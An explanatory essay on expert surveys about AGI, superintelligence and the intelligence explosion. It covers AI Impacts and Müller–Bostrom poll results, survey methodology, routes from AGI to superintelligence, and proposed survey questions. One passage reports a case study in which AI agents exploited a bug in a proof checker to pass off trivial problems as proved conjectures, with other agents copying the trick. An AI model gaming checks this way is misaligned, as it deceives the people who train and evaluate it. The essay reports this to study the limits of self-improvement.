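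Even 1.35 may be too high if AI does the easiest tasks first. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot picks 26 out of 100 apples, all from the lowest branches, picking those might have taken a person only 10% of the day, so the harvest would go about 1.1 times as fast.

An explosion also requires the gains from faster research to produce AI that speeds up research again, without more people or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, examines this condition. It works through a series of simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research, according to a July 2026 note by two of the economists, published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Chan and colleagues summarize the paper as finding that productivity gains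 from AI haven't yet reached the level needed for progress to keep accelerating by itself, though newer systems are probably getting close. So AI already contributes a lot to building better AI, as the optimists say, but the skeptics are right that it isn't yet enough to sustain acceleration.

Forecasts of what happens next are much bolder than that finding. In *Automating AI Research*, published four months before the September paper, Anthropic's Clark (2026) gave a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor with no human involved. He called this a reluctant view, and it leaves open whether the resulting feedback would be strong enough for an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, went further in a November forecast whose title includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion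 Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

More data may not resolve the disagreement. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's policy research center CSET, people who expect acceleration and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works, and can interpret the same evidence differently. If Anthropic's 26% rose to 60%, for example, someone who expects acceleration could see it as most of the way to full automation, while someone who expects a plateau could say that AI had finished the easy tasks and that the remaining 40% would take far longer.

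Some data would be harder to dismiss. Chan and colleagues say better estimates of the feedback would require companies to reveal how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. It would also help to know whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Most of this information exists only inside the companies and may become harder to get. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected the companies to use research-capable AI only internally, and four expected them to release it to the public.

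## Do experts think superintelligence needs an intelligence explosion?

How strongly AI speeds up AI research would matter less if superintelligence could arrive without an intelligence explosion. Most experts probably think it could, but no published survey appears to have asked them. The best indirect evidence comes from polls about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. In polls from 2012 to 2023, the typical respondent thought superintelligence was unlikely within two years of human-level AI but gave it at least an even chance within thirty, which leaves plenty of time for slower progress than an explosion.

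The Cybernews poll of October 2026 came fairly close to asking what superintelligence requires, and 69.6% of the researchers said it needs a breakthrough. A breakthrough could start an intelligence explosion, but it could also be a single discovery by human researchers that barely changes the pace of later progress.

### The Müller–Bostrom poll

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the poll that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI more loosely than AI Impacts later did, as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...", with no limit on what it costs to run. They told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then asked how likely it was that there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" within two years of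 HLMI and within thirty years of it.

| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 10% | 60% |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 5% | 50% |
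| **Everyone** | **170 of 549 (31%)** | **10%** | **75%** |

The people at the AGI conferences gave by far the highest figures, and they supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Averaging the four groups' thirty-year medians gives 64% instead of 75%. The most-cited authors thought superintelligence within thirty years was a coin toss. (The total of 170 also counts some people twice, because they belonged to more than one group.)

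The thirty-year answers were very spread out, with a standard deviation of 35 points. If respondents had picked numbers between 0% and 100% at random, it would have been about 29, so the answers must have bunched toward the two ends. Many respondents were fairly sure that superintelligence would follow within thirty years, while a smaller group was fairly sure it wouldn't.

Müller and Bostrom also obtained the AI@50 results from the conference's organizers, including the number of voters, which AI Impacts couldn't find. Of the 123 people who voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 50 said "never".

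### Two and thirty years after HLMI

The closest question in AI Impacts' surveys is how likely vastly superhuman AI is within two years and within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues report a median estimate of 10% for two years in every round. For thirty years, the median was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 and 2023.

These thirty-year figures are lower than Müller and Bostrom's 75%, perhaps partly because the definitions differ. AI Impacts asked about AI that is vastly better than humans at *all* professions, whereas Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions. But AI Impacts counts the thirty years from a later point, when machines already beat human workers at every task, which should leave less progress to make. The difference in samples probably matters more. AI Impacts surveys people who publish at technical conferences, and its 2016 median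 of 50% matches the median among the most-cited authors Müller and Bostrom surveyed.

Both sets of answers put most of the probability after the second year.

### What a long gap suggests

A respondent might give superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty. If she thought that only an explosion could produce superintelligence, and that AI would set one off as soon as it matched people, she would put nearly all of that 75% in the first few years. She puts only 10% in the first two, so she probably either believes in a slower route or expects any explosion to start late.

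Under Müller and Bostrom's definition, it is quite plausible that an explosion would start late. Suppose the first HLMI costs $1 billion to run for a single research project. Few companies would hand their research over to it at that price. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, the $1 billion would take six years to fall to about $244,000, and the explosion might not begin until then. AI Impacts' definition rules out this delay because HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers, but a missing research method or a long government ban could still delay an explosion for decades.

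If someone forecasts a long gap between AGI and superintelligence, that is evidence, but not proof, that they see a route without an intelligence explosion. Someone who forecasts a short gap doesn't necessarily expect an explosion either. Current models are superhuman at many tasks and poor at others, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks too. If AI were far better than people at nine tenths of cognitive work and slightly worse at the rest, ordinary progress on the weak tenth could produce AGI one year and something close to superintelligence soon afterward.

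### Two surveys from 2026

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found a much shorter gap. The researchers invited 350 national security practitioners and experts and surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Among respondents, 63% expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035. They expected "ASI-like" systems about five years after the AGI-like ones. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili described superintelligence as "following closely behind" AGI (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

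If someone expects superintelligence five years after AGI, it is hard to tell whether they expect an intelligence explosion. An explosion starting at AGI would fit, since the argument that AI Impacts asks researchers to rate allows just under five years for progress to become ten times faster. Steady progress on AI's remaining weak spots would fit too.

Few respondents, or even none, may also have expected a gap of five years if the figure is the difference between the median date for AGI and the median date for superintelligence. Suppose three people expect AGI in 2030, 2032 and 2034, and superintelligence in 2050, 2033 and 2037 respectively. The medians are 2032 and 2037, which are five years apart, but the individual gaps are 20 years, one year and three years.

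These respondents know a lot about defense and government. Of the 111, 87% had worked for the U.S. government, and more than 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. But most don't build AI, so the survey is better evidence of what officials are preparing for than of what AI researchers believe.

In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, many of them leaders in AI safety, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The published forecasts don't cover how long superintelligence would take to follow AGI.

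### How much belief in a slower route do the numbers imply?

If one person gives a probability for superintelligence and a probability for an explosion, simple arithmetic sets a minimum for how likely she must think superintelligence without an explosion is:

P(superintelligence without an explosion) ≥ P(superintelligence) − P(explosion)

Suppose an expert gives superintelligence a 75% chance and an intelligence explosion a 50% chance. Even if she thinks every explosion would lead to superintelligence, that accounts for only 50 of the 75 percentage points. She must therefore give superintelligence without an explosion at least a 25% chance, so she can't consistently believe that superintelligence needs one. If she thinks some explosions would stop short of superintelligence, that chance is higher and could reach 50%.

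Both probabilities have to cover the same period. If her 75% is for the thirty years after HLMI and her 50% is for an explosion in the first five, she might also see a 25% chance of an explosion in years 6 to 30. Explosions could then account for the full 75%, so the minimum probability of superintelligence without an explosion would be zero.

Both probabilities also have to come from the same person. If one researcher gives superintelligence a 75% chance and a colleague gives an explosion 50%, the first researcher may also think an explosion is 75% likely. The bound holds for a group's averages if every member answers both questions, because it holds for each member. But if a group's median is higher for superintelligence than for an explosion, that shows only that at least one member gave superintelligence the higher probability.

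AI Impacts gives questions to random subsets of its respondents, so comparing averages across subsets is reasonable in principle, but a figure for the probability of an explosion is hard to find. In 2023, respondents rated the explosion argument at about 44% on average, but that is a rating of an argument rather than a forecast for the thirty years after HLMI. Subtracting it from the 60% median for vastly superhuman AI within thirty years, which leaves 16 points, also mixes an average with a median.

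AI Impacts' 80% median for a dramatic speedup in technological progress within thirty years of HLMI covers the right period, but subtracting it from 60% gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum. As a probability of an explosion, 80% is surely too high, because a speedup spread over thirty years could be far too gradual to count as one. The other proxy gives a minimum of 16 points, but neither proxy measures what is needed. A survey that asked each person for both probabilities over the same thirty years would be far more informative.

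### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Researchers have described alternatives to an intelligence explosion more clearly in papers than in surveys. Genewein and colleagues, a group of 14 who nearly all work at Google DeepMind, set out four routes from AGI to superintelligence, only one of which is recursive improvement. They also write that it is unclear whether recursive self-improvement will play any role in the transition, so they don't think superintelligence requires it. Because they are one group, mostly at one company, their views can't show what experts in general believe.

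They define AGI as a system that performs like a median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, by their definition, must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish perhaps ten times faster. It can be one system or millions of copies working together. Any such superintelligence would also meet Bostrom's less demanding definition, which compares machines with people rather than with whole research fields.

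The first route is to keep scaling up. According to Genewein and colleagues, over the last decade hardware has given about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, investment in it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these increase "effective compute", the amount of computation after allowing for better algorithms, roughly tenfold a year. Model performance has usually improved predictably as compute grows, so AI might pass human level the same way it approached it, through a series of larger models. Progress wouldn't have to accelerate. If every tenfold increase in effective compute brought the same gain in ability, AI would gain that amount each year until it was superintelligent.

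The most obvious obstacle to scaling is money. If spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year, an annual budget of $1 billion would reach about $9.5 trillion after ten years. A shortage of data could slow it too. Compute alone also has limits, because blind search soon becomes impractical, as it does in chess. Genewein and colleagues conclude that, in practice, individual models will need new ideas as well as more compute to keep improving.

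The second route is a new paradigm, which could mean chips that work more like neurons, or models that learn by trial and error from the start instead of first learning to predict text. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this problem the abstraction barrier, and a new paradigm might be the only way around it. They think it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science from before Newton, would arrive at general relativity.

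Nobody can forecast when a new paradigm will appear, or whether one will. When Müller and Bostrom's poll asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 47.9% of respondents picked cognitive science, 39.6% picked artificial neural networks, and 32.5% picked methods that were still completely unknown. Neural networks have since been the basis of nearly all progress. Even after a breakthrough, progress might be slow. If AI has to test new concepts against the physical world, it can learn only as fast as experiments run. It might then take decades to become superintelligent, advancing at roughly the pace of ordinary science.

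On the third route, large groups of AIs do what no group of people can, even though no single AI gets much smarter than a person. AGIs could divide up problems as companies and research institutes do, with some advantages over human staff. A company can copy a trained AI, memories included, in far less time than it takes to train a person. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the organization would need fewer layers of management.

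Scale alone might be enough, by rough arithmetic. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of work. To match that in one year, a developer would need 200,000 expert-level copies running at human speed. If it could run only 200 when expert-level AI first appeared, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would get it to 200,000 in three years. Without further improvement in algorithms, growth in hardware and investment would get it there in a little over five years. Neither case requires an AI to improve another AI. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of much faster human-level systems wouldn't amount to superintelligence, and they think the main question may be how long scaling can continue.

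The arithmetic is optimistic because it starts with expert-level ability, and 200,000 copies of a median person couldn't do the work of a physics department. Extra copies also don't help with steps that have to happen in order. If a ten-year project includes two years of experiments that each depend on the result of the last, no number of copies running at human speed could finish it in one year. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, and it isn't clear how much copies of one model could specialize. Errors may also spread quickly among the copies if they persuade one another.

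The fourth route is recursive improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own code or produces data, proofs and tools that make its successors more capable. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself, without changing its underlying design. Groups of AIs could also improve by specializing and using the resources they save to add more members. Any of these processes might lead to an explosion, produce steady gains, or stall, so someone can expect superintelligence to come from recursive improvement without expecting an explosion.

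Such a loop could stop because it is hard to tell whether a new system is better than the old one. Once AI surpasses people, people can no longer check its work against their own, and automated tests may not be reliable. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a conjecture for a trivial problem, and some others copied the trick. A training process that relied on that checker would have rewarded cheating as progress in mathematics. Chip factories and slow experiments could also hold the loop back.

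### Must AI do the research beyond human level?

Someone who thinks an explosion is necessary could answer that these routes rely on people to keep making discoveries, and that people won't be able to. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that believers in an explosion often see a critical threshold somewhere around human intelligence, though it found little consensus on what would happen after AGI. The case for necessity might go like this:

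1. People can build AI up to about their own level, but the research needed to go much further is too hard for them.
2. So AI has to do that research.
3. When AI does the research, each improvement speeds up the next.
4. So AI can get from human level to superintelligence only through an explosion.

The first step is doubtful because people have already built machines that surpass them at particular tasks. AlphaZero's designers couldn't play chess as well as it does, but they only had to design a process that would learn. The best reply is that a chess game has a clear winner, whereas nobody has a comparable test for general intelligence. But some achievements are much easier to check than to produce. A person who could never design a fusion reactor can see whether one generates power. People may well need AI's help to judge harder cases, and they would surely want its help with the research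 anyway, so it is reasonable to grant the second step for the sake of argument.

The argument fails at the third step. AI could do all the research without progress accelerating, if new ideas became harder to find as quickly as AI researchers became more productive. Something similar has happened with computer chips. Engineers have long used computers to design the chips for better computers, which creates a kind of feedback loop. Yet Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep chips improving at roughly the same exponential rate. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months, but it might need all of them just to keep up the old pace.

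*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) likewise argues that AI-led research isn't enough for an explosion if ideas get harder to find too quickly, or if extra AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of computing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more basic point that a larger role for AI in research doesn't by itself show that each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next.

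So if people can't do the research needed to build superintelligence, AI has to lead it, which is a weaker requirement than an intelligence explosion. The two requirements are equivalent only under a loose definition, such as Muehlhauser's, that counts any self-improvement leading far beyond human level as an explosion.

Growth can slow down without stopping, though a defender of the necessity claim could still argue that AI-led research will either take off or stall. In the model of the feedback loop with *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, yet capability still rises 32-fold in five units of time. Progress would stall just above human level only if something blocked it, and most of the candidates would block an explosion too. For example, if physics or the nature of intelligence set a ceiling there, AI would hit it however fast it was improving.

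An explosion is therefore necessary only if something stops slow progress but not fast progress, as a deadline would. Suppose steady progress would take twenty years to get from AGI to superintelligence, but investors would fund ever-larger models for only eight, or governments would agree on a ban after eight. Superintelligence would then arrive only if an explosion produced it before the deadline. Genewein and colleagues list rising costs and deliberate slowdowns among the things that could hold AI back, so such a deadline is a real possibility. But the explosion would be necessary only because of what investors and governments chose to do. With more patient investors or no ban, steady progress could still produce superintelligence in twenty years.

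## How are these surveys conducted?

Most of the evidence on both claims comes from surveys designed for other purposes. Researchers running such a survey have to decide who counts as an expert, how to reach those people, what to ask each of them, and how to combine their answers into a single date. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 is a good example because it is the latest round of a well-documented series, and because two of its questions that seem almost identical produced dates 56 years apart.

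### Finding experts and getting them to answer

There is no official list of AI experts, so for its 2024 round AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Anyone can check this rule, and it stops the organizers from picking people they agree with. But it gives a student who helped with one paper the same weight as someone with thirty years in the field. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Most are presumably not experts in the economics of research either, which matters a lot for whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

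The rule also excludes people who publish elsewhere or not at all. Portfolio reports that researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, company researchers were more confident than academics about automating AI research. A survey that included more company researchers would probably have found more belief in an intelligence explosion, though they aren't necessarily better judges of whether one will happen.

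A rule still has to become a list of addresses. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from publications and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, partly by searching other papers and other sources. The 2024 round went to 19,874 addresses and brought in 2,052 responses, or 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis. So 472 responses, nearly a quarter of the total, came from people outside the group it wanted to survey. (The response rate of 15% for 2023 leaves out 1,607 addresses that didn't work. As a share of all the addresses it was 14%, which is the fairer comparison with 10%.)

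The invitations are deliberately vague, because an invitation to a survey about intelligence explosions would appeal most to people who already have strong views on the subject. In 2023, AI Impacts described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.

AI Impacts tested whether payment was worthwhile before offering it to everyone. It offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. At $50 each, 2,000 responses cost $100,000. Reminders are cheaper and also seem to work well. In 2022 the first emails had a response rate of 8% or 9%, and several reminders raised it to about 17%.

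### Who sees which question

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts shows most questions to only 5% to 50% of respondents, chosen at random. Random selection also lets it test how wording affects answers. When it shows each respondent one of two wordings at random, the two groups differ only by chance in age, employer and opinions. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the cause must be the wording.

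One of these experiments tests whether the way a survey asks for a date changes the answer. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with settled views should give consistent answers to both questions. But in 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date was 17 years away for people asked for years and 34 years away for people asked for probabilities. The published figure of 24 years combines the two.

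Asking each respondent only some of the questions makes the results less precise. If all 2,778 people in the 2023 survey had answered the question about the explosion argument, the margin of error for a share near 50% would have been less than two percentage points. With the 299 who did answer it, the margin is nearly six. When different people answer two questions, researchers also can't compare one person's answers to both, which a good test of the necessity claim requires.

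AI Impacts also tests its questions beforehand by having people think aloud as they answer. This can reveal, for example, that someone has mistaken a question about what machines will be able to do for one about what companies will buy.

### What happens to "never"

The AI Impacts question about HLMI has blank boxes for numbers and no "never" option. Some people type "never" or "infinity" anyway. In 2022 AI Impacts replaced such answers with the latest year anyone else had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years.

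Replacing "never" with a number is a sensible way to keep these people in the average, and Grace and colleagues say the exact number made no difference. But the method is a poor way to find out who rejects computability, because respondents have to think of typing "never" without a prompt, and only the half who were asked for a number of years can do so. The strongest denial the other half can give is 0% for the next 40 years, which someone who expects HLMI in 2150 might also enter.

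AI Impacts discards some answers. In 2023 it dropped 555 in which the probability fell over time, such as a 40% chance of a milestone within 10 years and a 30% chance within 20. Such answers are inconsistent, because any milestone reached within 10 years is also reached within 20.

### Turning the answers into one date

Each respondent's three answers give three points on a curve, and AI Impacts combines the curves of everyone who answered:

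1. It draws a smooth curve near each person's three points, using a family of curves called gamma distributions. Two numbers fix the shape of such a curve, so it can't always pass through all three points exactly.
2. For each future year, it averages the heights of all the curves. This gives the group's average probability that the milestone will have happened by then.
3. The year in which the average reaches 50% becomes the headline date.

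Suppose three respondents give a 50% chance of success within 10, 20 and 200 years, respectively. For simplicity, each thinks the chance of success is the same every year until it happens, which is a special case of a gamma distribution.

| Respondent | 50% date | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | 82% |
| B | 20 years | 58% |
| C | 200 years | 8% |
| **Average of the three curves** | **about 25 years** | **just under 50%** |

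Averaging the three dates instead would give 77 years, because C's answer would dominate. Taking the middle date would give 20 years and ignore how far away C's answer is. All three methods are defensible ways to summarize the same opinions. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines both the fitting and the averaging, and notes that they require several judgment calls.

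Because every gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, the fitted curves can't show how likely researchers think HLMI is to happen at all, which bears on the question of computability. If a respondent thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never exist, the curve can match her answers for the next few decades, but it will later rise past 70%. The far end of the combined curve therefore comes largely from the formula, not from respondents' answers. The surveys can still support a statement such as "at least 50% by 2042".

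### Why are the two dates 56 years apart?

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task (HLMI) and others when machines will be able to do every occupation (full automation of labor). In all four rounds, respondents put full automation decades later than HLMI. This seems inconsistent, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

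| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures up to 2023 are from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 are from Portfolio, which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 survey. The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation has shrunk since 2022, mainly because both dates have moved closer to the present. In 2024, HLMI was forecast to be 18 years away and full automation about 74, which is roughly four times as far, the same ratio as in 2023.

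AI Impacts randomly assigns people to each version, so a difference between the two groups can't explain a gap this large. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, far larger than the one from asking for years instead of probabilities. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it, but they mention several differences between the questions.

One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", so respondents to the other question might be allowing for wars and other disasters. But they would need to be very pessimistic for this to explain the whole gap. If they gave full automation an 80% chance by 2098 assuming nothing went badly wrong, they would have to expect a 37.5% chance of a disaster that prevented it to bring that down to 50%. So the missing assumption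 probably explains only part of the gap.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before asking people when full automation will happen, AI Impacts asks them when machines will be able to do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asks them to name a job that will be among the last that machines can do, and to estimate when that will happen. Someone who has just estimated that machines won't match the best therapists until 2120 can hardly say they will match everyone by 2045. People in the HLMI group don't answer these questions about specific jobs, so they may not think of jobs as hard to automate as a therapist's.

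The word "occupation" may also make people think about hiring. The instructions for both questions say "Think feasibility, not adoption", yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation as requiring both capability and economic deployment. If specialists writing a report can read the question that way, researchers hurrying through a survey may too.

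Respondents may not think very hard about what their dates imply. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether respondents really expect people to have AI that does everything better and then "sit on that for several generations", while the AI does AI research better and more cheaply than humans.

Their answers about what follows HLMI make the gap even harder to explain. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at *all* professions within thirty years of HLMI. If HLMI arrived in 2047, that would mean by 2077. Yet the people asked about occupations put the 50% date for machines that are merely better and cheaper at 2116. Comparing a median with an average of curves may exaggerate the mismatch, but it seems unlikely to account for all 39 years.

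AI Impacts could test some of these explanations with its existing method. It could ask some of the HLMI group about particular jobs first, and add the assumption about disruption to some copies of the full automation question. If either change brought the HLMI and full automation dates closer together, that would show which difference mattered.

The gap weakens the evidence on timing more than the evidence on computability, because both combined forecasts reach 50% by 2098. But a question about "thirty years after HLMI" has no clear meaning if some respondents imagine that machines can do every job at that point and others think that is still fifty years away.

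### Conference polls, interviews and Delphi surveys

A conference poll is much simpler to run. The organizers already have a list of attendees, who are likely to pay them some attention, so response rates can be high. Müller and Bostrom got 65% from two AGI conferences. The weakness is that the respondents all chose to attend a conference on a particular subject, which is probably why the AGI attendees were so confident about superintelligence.

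Interviews are better than questionnaires for finding out what people mean. The 25 that Field and colleagues conducted were semi-structured, which means the interviewers prepared questions but could follow up on the answers. If a participant says she doubts an intelligence explosion, an interviewer can ask whether she doubts that progress would accelerate or only that it would do so within five years, whereas a questionnaire would record either doubt as "unlikely". But each interview can take up to an hour, so interviewing as many people as took AI Impacts' 2023 survey would take well over a year of full-time work, and analyzing the answers would take much longer.

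In a Delphi survey, participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with famous colleagues, and participants can change their minds after reading an argument they had missed. A recent example is a study of AI risks by the University of Queensland and MIT's FutureTech research group. It ran for three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

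The disadvantage of a Delphi survey is that the answers are no longer independent. When 1,580 people answer alone, some will be too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and these errors partly cancel in the average. After a round of comments, one persuasive but mistaken participant may push many others in the same direction. Agreement at the end of a Delphi survey is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who answered alone.

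In the MIT study, 272 experts from a range of sectors in 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of risk under two scenarios, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). With no extra precautions, they judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. With cost-effective precautions, the number fell to five. Because the same experts judged both scenarios, the comparison shows how much difference they think precautions would make. A survey could use the same method to study whether experts think superintelligence needs an intelligence explosion, by asking the same people how likely superintelligence is with one and without one.

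The Delphi survey closest to this subject is by the futurist David Wood, and Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* lists its questions and some of the participants' comments. Wood invited everyone who believed they had good insights to share, and asked them to post their answers on their own blogs too. He said the survey was "*Not* an opinion poll" and wasn't meant to measure the weight of expert opinion. He planned to add the most useful comments to the page every few weeks so that people could revise their answers, and to stop when further rounds added little. Because the invitation was open, percentages would describe only the people who chose to respond, so the survey is useful for its comments.

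Wood's definition of AGI helps avoid a confusion that affects other polls, because it makes no assumption about whether AGI is conscious or "actually understands" anything. A participant who agrees with Searle can therefore still expect AGI. But the definition also requires an AGI to be at least as good as people at working out, unaided, how to improve its own abilities, which makes it easier to expect recursive self-improvement as soon as AGI exists. A participant called bioshok wanted to go further and define AGI as an intelligence that, with enough resources, could improve itself until it became superintelligent. By that definition, every AGI could become superintelligent by improving itself, so there would be no point in asking experts whether it could.

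The survey asks when AGI will be 50% likely to exist, and the answers include "AGI will never exist". One reason for delay listed in Wood's notes on this question is that general intelligence may depend on "mysterious aspects of the human brain" that computer hardware can't duplicate. This is close to the question of whether intelligence is computable, but an answer of "never" again doesn't show which reason a participant had in mind. The options also jump from "50 years" to "beyond 2200", so someone who expects AGI in 2120 has no accurate choice. One anonymous participant suggested also asking when AGI becomes 20% and 80% likely, much as AI Impacts asks for three points.

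### Draft questions on both claims

A survey could measure both claims with six questions. The first four are about computability and the things people confuse with it:

1. How likely is it that some computer program could do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled adult? Judge it only by the quality of its work. Assume the program fits in a large data center but can use as much time and working memory as it needs. Ignore whether anyone will ever write it. (0–100%)
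2. Suppose such a program exists. How likely is it that one could work as fast as a person while using no more electricity than the world generates today? (0–100%)
3. In what year will the chance that someone has built such a fast, affordable system reach 10%, 50% and 90%? You can answer "never" to any of these. If you do, what is the main reason? (No such program is possible / it would need too much computing power / people won't find it / people will choose not to build it / something else)
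4. Would such a system be conscious? (Yes / no / it depends on how it works)

"Some computer program" includes methods that nobody has thought of, so people who expect neural networks to fail can still give a high probability. "Nearly all" avoids a problem with the AI@50 poll, which asked about "every aspect", so that people could answer "never" because of a single exception. Allowing unlimited time and memory separates computability from tractability, which question 2 covers. Question 2 sets a generous limit on electricity so that a low answer reflects doubt about tractability and not just concern about the price.

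The data center in question 1 limits the length of the program. Without a limit, a program could store a good reply to every possible conversation. If conversations are 1,000 words long and people use 10,000 different words, there are 10^4000 possible conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but an unlimited memory could hold them all. A philosopher might therefore reasonably answer "100%" without believing anything interesting about minds. The limit makes the question slightly narrower than whether intelligence is computable, but probably few people think it is computable only by a program too long to fit in a data center.

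The question about consciousness is there partly to give people who care about the topic a place to discuss it, so that it stays out of their other answers. For the same reason, it might be better to tell them at the start that the question is coming.

In the other two questions, AGI would mean a system that meets the conditions in questions 1 and 2. Superintelligence would mean AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts in virtually every field. An intelligence explosion would mean that AI systems, by working on AI, make progress in the field at least ten times faster within five years.

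5. Suppose AGI exists, and that money, laws and disasters never stop AI research. Is there a realistic way, even an unlikely one, for AI to become superintelligent without an intelligence explosion happening first? (Yes / no, because slower progress would stop too soon / no, because AI can't become superintelligent at all)
6. Now think about the thirty years after AGI as you really expect them to go. Divide 100% among these outcomes: an explosion followed by superintelligence; an explosion but no superintelligence; superintelligence with no explosion first; neither.

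Question 5 is about whether superintelligence needs an intelligence explosion, and it includes "even an unlikely one" so that people don't answer "no" just because they expect an explosion. The word "realistic" rules out flukes, such as a random string of code that happens to be superintelligent. The supposition about money, laws and disasters excludes cases where slow progress fails only because people give up. There are two kinds of "no" because people who think superintelligence is impossible would otherwise be counted as believing that it needs an explosion.

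Question 6 is about likelihood and has respondents divide 100% among possible outcomes. This should be manageable, since AI Impacts already uses the same format to ask about possible effects of HLMI. The answers directly give each respondent's probability of superintelligence without an explosion, so nobody has to estimate it by subtracting one group's answer from another's. Both questions should therefore go to the same people. The definition refers to AI progress, whereas AI Impacts' question refers to technology in general.

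Researchers have already tried asking people to suppose something before they answer. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts on forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent prediction records) how fast AI would progress if various things happened. Answering such questions takes more effort than guessing a date, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

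All six questions should also offer "no view" and "the question is ill-posed", with space to explain. "No view" is for people who accept the question but haven't formed an opinion. They are probably common, since only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 told AI Impacts they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Others may have thought about the question a great deal and decided it is ill-posed, for instance because "better than a person" makes no sense across so many different tasks. AI Impacts' question about an intelligence explosion offers only five levels of probability, so both groups might choose "about even chance".

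Some people may also choose "No view" when they could have given a useful answer after a minute's thought. The organizers could test for this by hiding the option from a random half of respondents. If the other answers kept the same proportions in both halves, the option would not be skewing the results.

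## How much can the answers be trusted?

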